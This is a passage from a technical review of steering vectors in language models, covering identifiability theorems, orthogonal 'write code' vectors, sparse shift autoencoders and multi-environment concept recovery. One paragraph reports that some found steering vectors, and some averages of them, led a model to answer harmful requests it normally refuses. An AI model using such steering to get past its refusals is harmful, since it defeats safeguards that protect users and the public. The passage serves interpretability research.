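The last two columns make it less clear what this result means. There is no reason to expect a random vector to make text polite or funny, so the scores more likely hardly responded to steering. Venkatesh and Kurapath instead take these columns as further evidence of equivalence. They also expected the scores under v and v + u to be highly correlated, but the correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.41. An insensitive score makes it easier to find no difference, although they describe their word-based scoring as a conservative test.

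A later version of the paper replaces these rules with trained classifiers, drops humour, and adds sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. The average d is again small, at 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. In a separate test with 50 random vectors, it was higher, at 0.24 to 0.29, for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama.

Even with better classifiers, the test would give the same result whether or not the argument's first step is true. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 1/64 with any given direction. Suppose politeness depends on the activation's inner product with one reading direction, and v is well aligned with it. Adding a random vector as long as v would change the politeness score by only a few per cent, even if the later layers ignored nothing.

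The random vector can also change other things about the output. The first version of the paper estimates that only 20% to 25% of it lies in ignored directions. In the later version, the added vector often changed raw token scores almost as much as steering did. The experiments thus show that v and v + u give similar politeness scores, whereas the theorem is about vectors that give the same outputs. For someone who wants to change only politeness, a vector that also makes answers French is worse than v, even though it may get the same politeness score.

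The later version also compares the average difference with the first principal component of the same activations. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet d never exceeded about 0.25. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so we would expect some of these vectors to point the wrong way and reduce the trait. The similar scores may therefore again mean that neither vector had much effect.

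*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports that in Gemma-3 12B, a steering vector trained on one set of questions also changed the model's behaviour on a second set, although it did not align with the vector trained on the second set. However, the first vector acted at an earlier layer, so the layers in between may have turned its effect into something closer to the second vector.

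### Hundreds of perpendicular vectors that make a model write code

*I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (2024) gives a more striking example. It started from a vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, which has 2,048 dimensions, answer in Python when added at layer 8. It then used gradient descent to find another vector, perpendicular to the first, that produced similar activations at layer 16. Repeating this, with each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones, gave 1,558 vectors before their lengths began to shrink to zero. Most of the first 800 or so made the model write code, and they worked on several types of prompt. By about the 1,030th, most produced refusals or answers that the model would normally refuse to give.

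A single feature for code could explain all 800 vectors. Suppose the model writes code whenever the added vector's inner product with a reading direction r is large enough. The shortest vector that achieves this points along r. Mutually perpendicular vectors can achieve it too, but their squared cosines with r add up to at most one, so 800 of them with equal lengths must each be at least √800, or about 28, times as long as the shortest. The new vectors were much longer than the original, which had a length of 7. When the author scaled some of them down to that length, the model refused the request as usual.

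This explanation also implies that averages of the vectors should work, because if several vectors have the same inner product with r, so does their average. The same follows from Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument, since if Jv is the same for every vector, it is also the same for their average. But averaging the first 20 vectors produced a refusal. The average of three made the model answer the harmful request in ordinary prose, and the average of two sometimes produced code and sometimes a refusal. Nonlinear effects must therefore contribute, as expected with such long vectors.

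The author of the post offers two possible explanations and is not convinced by either:

- The model may store common features several times over, so that it can use whichever copy interferes least with everything else. The author found fewer vectors for two behaviours that seem rarer, answering as an alien species and posing science problems. But the author noticed this only afterwards, and 800 copies seem too many.
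- The vectors may be artificial inputs that exploit the network and never occur in normal use. Their length supports this, although the search did not penalise length. On the other hand, they work across prompts, and it isn't clear why the number of such vectors would depend on the behaviour.

The author suggests having the model write code many times and checking whether any of the vectors appear strongly in its activations.

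### What activations can rule out

That test uses more than the model's outputs. Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the analyst can see the activations at one layer, but their definition of equivalence compares only outputs. If activations never move along v₀ when a text becomes more polite, then v + v₀ is not the direction in which politeness changes them, even if it steers the model well.

The average difference can still vary with the choice of texts, as it did for the concept of repetition. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compared seven types of prompt and found that the resulting vectors often pointed in different directions and that none was clearly better than the rest. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* recommends checking how well the differences from individual pairs agree, because low agreement suggests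 that no single direction represents the behaviour well.

Activations can also mislead about what a vector will do. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) found directions in the outputs of attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention, that reliably distinguish texts with a concept from texts without it. But adding such a direction suppresses the concept and subtracting it promotes the concept, so an analyst who relied on activations alone would get the sign of the effect wrong.

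### Assumptions about the concepts

Venkatesh and Kurapath list four kinds of information that could narrow the choice of vector, but test none of them. The first is independence, which would let ICA recover the directions from activations, though they acknowledge that traits such as formality and politeness may not be independent.

Another is consistency between layers. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest that a component with no effect on the output at one layer would usually become visible at the next, where an analyst could filter it out. This can't be right in their linear model, because if v₀ has no effect on the output at layer 8, then whatever layer 9 turns it into can't affect the output either.

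They also consider sparsity, assuming that the true steering vector has only a few nonzero coordinates. But whether a vector is sparse depends on the choice of coordinates, which is arbitrary in the residual stream. A more plausible assumption is that few concepts change between two similar texts. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, train an autoencoder on the differences between paired activations, where several unknown concepts may change in each pair. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in appeal, colour and texture but not in shape.

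They prove that the autoencoder recovers the concepts' writing directions, up to order and scale, if:

- the activations are a linear function of the concepts;
- the directions of the concepts that change are linearly independent, so there are no more of them than dimensions;
- for any two of these concepts, some pairs change one without the other;
- the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

The last condition matters for grammar. In the earlier example of French nouns, if a fraction p of the pairs change both gender and number and the rest change only one, the correct directions give 1 + p nonzero values per pair on average. The mixtures, such as "feminine plural versus masculine singular", give 2 − p, so the wrong answer is sparser when more than half of the pairs change both. The theorem excludes this case because gender and number each take only two values.

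Joshi and colleagues report that their method recovered concepts from the activations of several language models and often outperformed ordinary SAEs. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) builds on this approach by pairing each activation from one set of texts with its nearest neighbour in a contrasting set.

### Varied datasets

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, use several datasets, which they call environments, instead of pairs. One is a base dataset of ordinary examples. Each of the others is a selection from it that favours particular values of one or more concepts. They prove that n + 2 environments are typically enough to identify n concepts. For five concepts, seven datasets would typically be enough, even if a thousand factors generated the data. Most earlier theorems would require about a thousand datasets in that case.

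For one concept, such as formality, that means the base dataset and two selections with different target levels of formality, b₁ and b₂. Suppose a·z measures the formality of an example with representation z, and the selection keeps examples whose formality is near the target, with Gaussian error of variance σ². Comparing how common z is in the two selections gives

log [p₁(z) / p₂(z)] = (b₁ − b₂)(a·z)/σ² + constant.

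Everything the two selections have in common cancels out, leaving the reading direction a. Rajendran and colleagues suspect that one fewer environment might be enough.

When there are several concepts, for any two of them some dataset must select for the first but not the second. The analyst doesn't need to know which concepts each dataset selects for. The more demanding assumption is that selection depends only on those concepts. For example, if the texts chosen for formality are legal documents, the recovered direction will also include legal vocabulary.

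The theorem has had little testing on language models. In artificial data with two to four concepts, the recovered values had an average correlation of 0.86 to 0.98 with the true ones. The experiment on the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model covered only truthfulness and did not test the number of environments. For each question, Rajendran and colleagues averaged the differences between true and false answers, giving more weight to examples similar to the question. The weighted average raised accuracy on a test of truthfulness from 25.7% to 29.5%, compared with 28.8% for a single average vector, but it disturbed the model's other predictions more than the single vector did.

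A later paper, *Beyond identifiability* (2026), proves that even fewer environments are enough under a different causal model. For d hidden factors, a number proportional to log d is enough. Each environment results from an intervention that changes an unknown set of factors.

### Contrasts between behaviours

The outputs provide more information when the model has more than two kinds of behaviour. *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that judges from a short biography whether someone has a six-figure salary. It usually answers yes for lawyers and no for painters, whatever their gender. For occupations with medium incomes, such as accountants, it answers yes more often for men. This gives four classes of behaviour, two of them for medium-income occupations. Changing only the gender can move a biography between those two, and changing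 only the occupation can move it from the lawyers' class to the painters'.

Goyal and colleagues' method compresses the final activations into a few coordinates that predict the class, and requires that some examples from different classes differ in only one coordinate. They prove that this recovers the concepts, up to order and scale, if the log-odds between classes are linear in the concepts and each concept is the only one that needs to change between some pair of classes. Two classes, such as polite and rude answers, form only one pair, so they can identify only one concept.

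Goyal and colleagues tested the method on real biographies but simulated the yes-or-no behaviour, so that they knew which concepts determined it. The recovered coordinates' correlations with gender and occupation averaged 0.85 in DistilBERT, 0.79 in Qwen-7B and 0.81 in Llama-3.1-8B. Without the requirement that some examples differ in one coordinate, the averages were 0.32, 0.69 and 0.54. These results show that the method can find the two concepts in real activations, but they do not show that the models' own answers depend on those concepts.

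Goyal and colleagues ran the only test on a model's own behaviour, using refusals by Llama-3.1-8B and a Qwen model. They divided prompts into three classes by the probability of refusal and found two coordinates, which they interpret as harmfulness and topic. Nobody knows the true concepts here, so nobody can check the interpretation or the assumption behind it. They also only read the coordinates from the activations, and leave using them to steer the model to future work.
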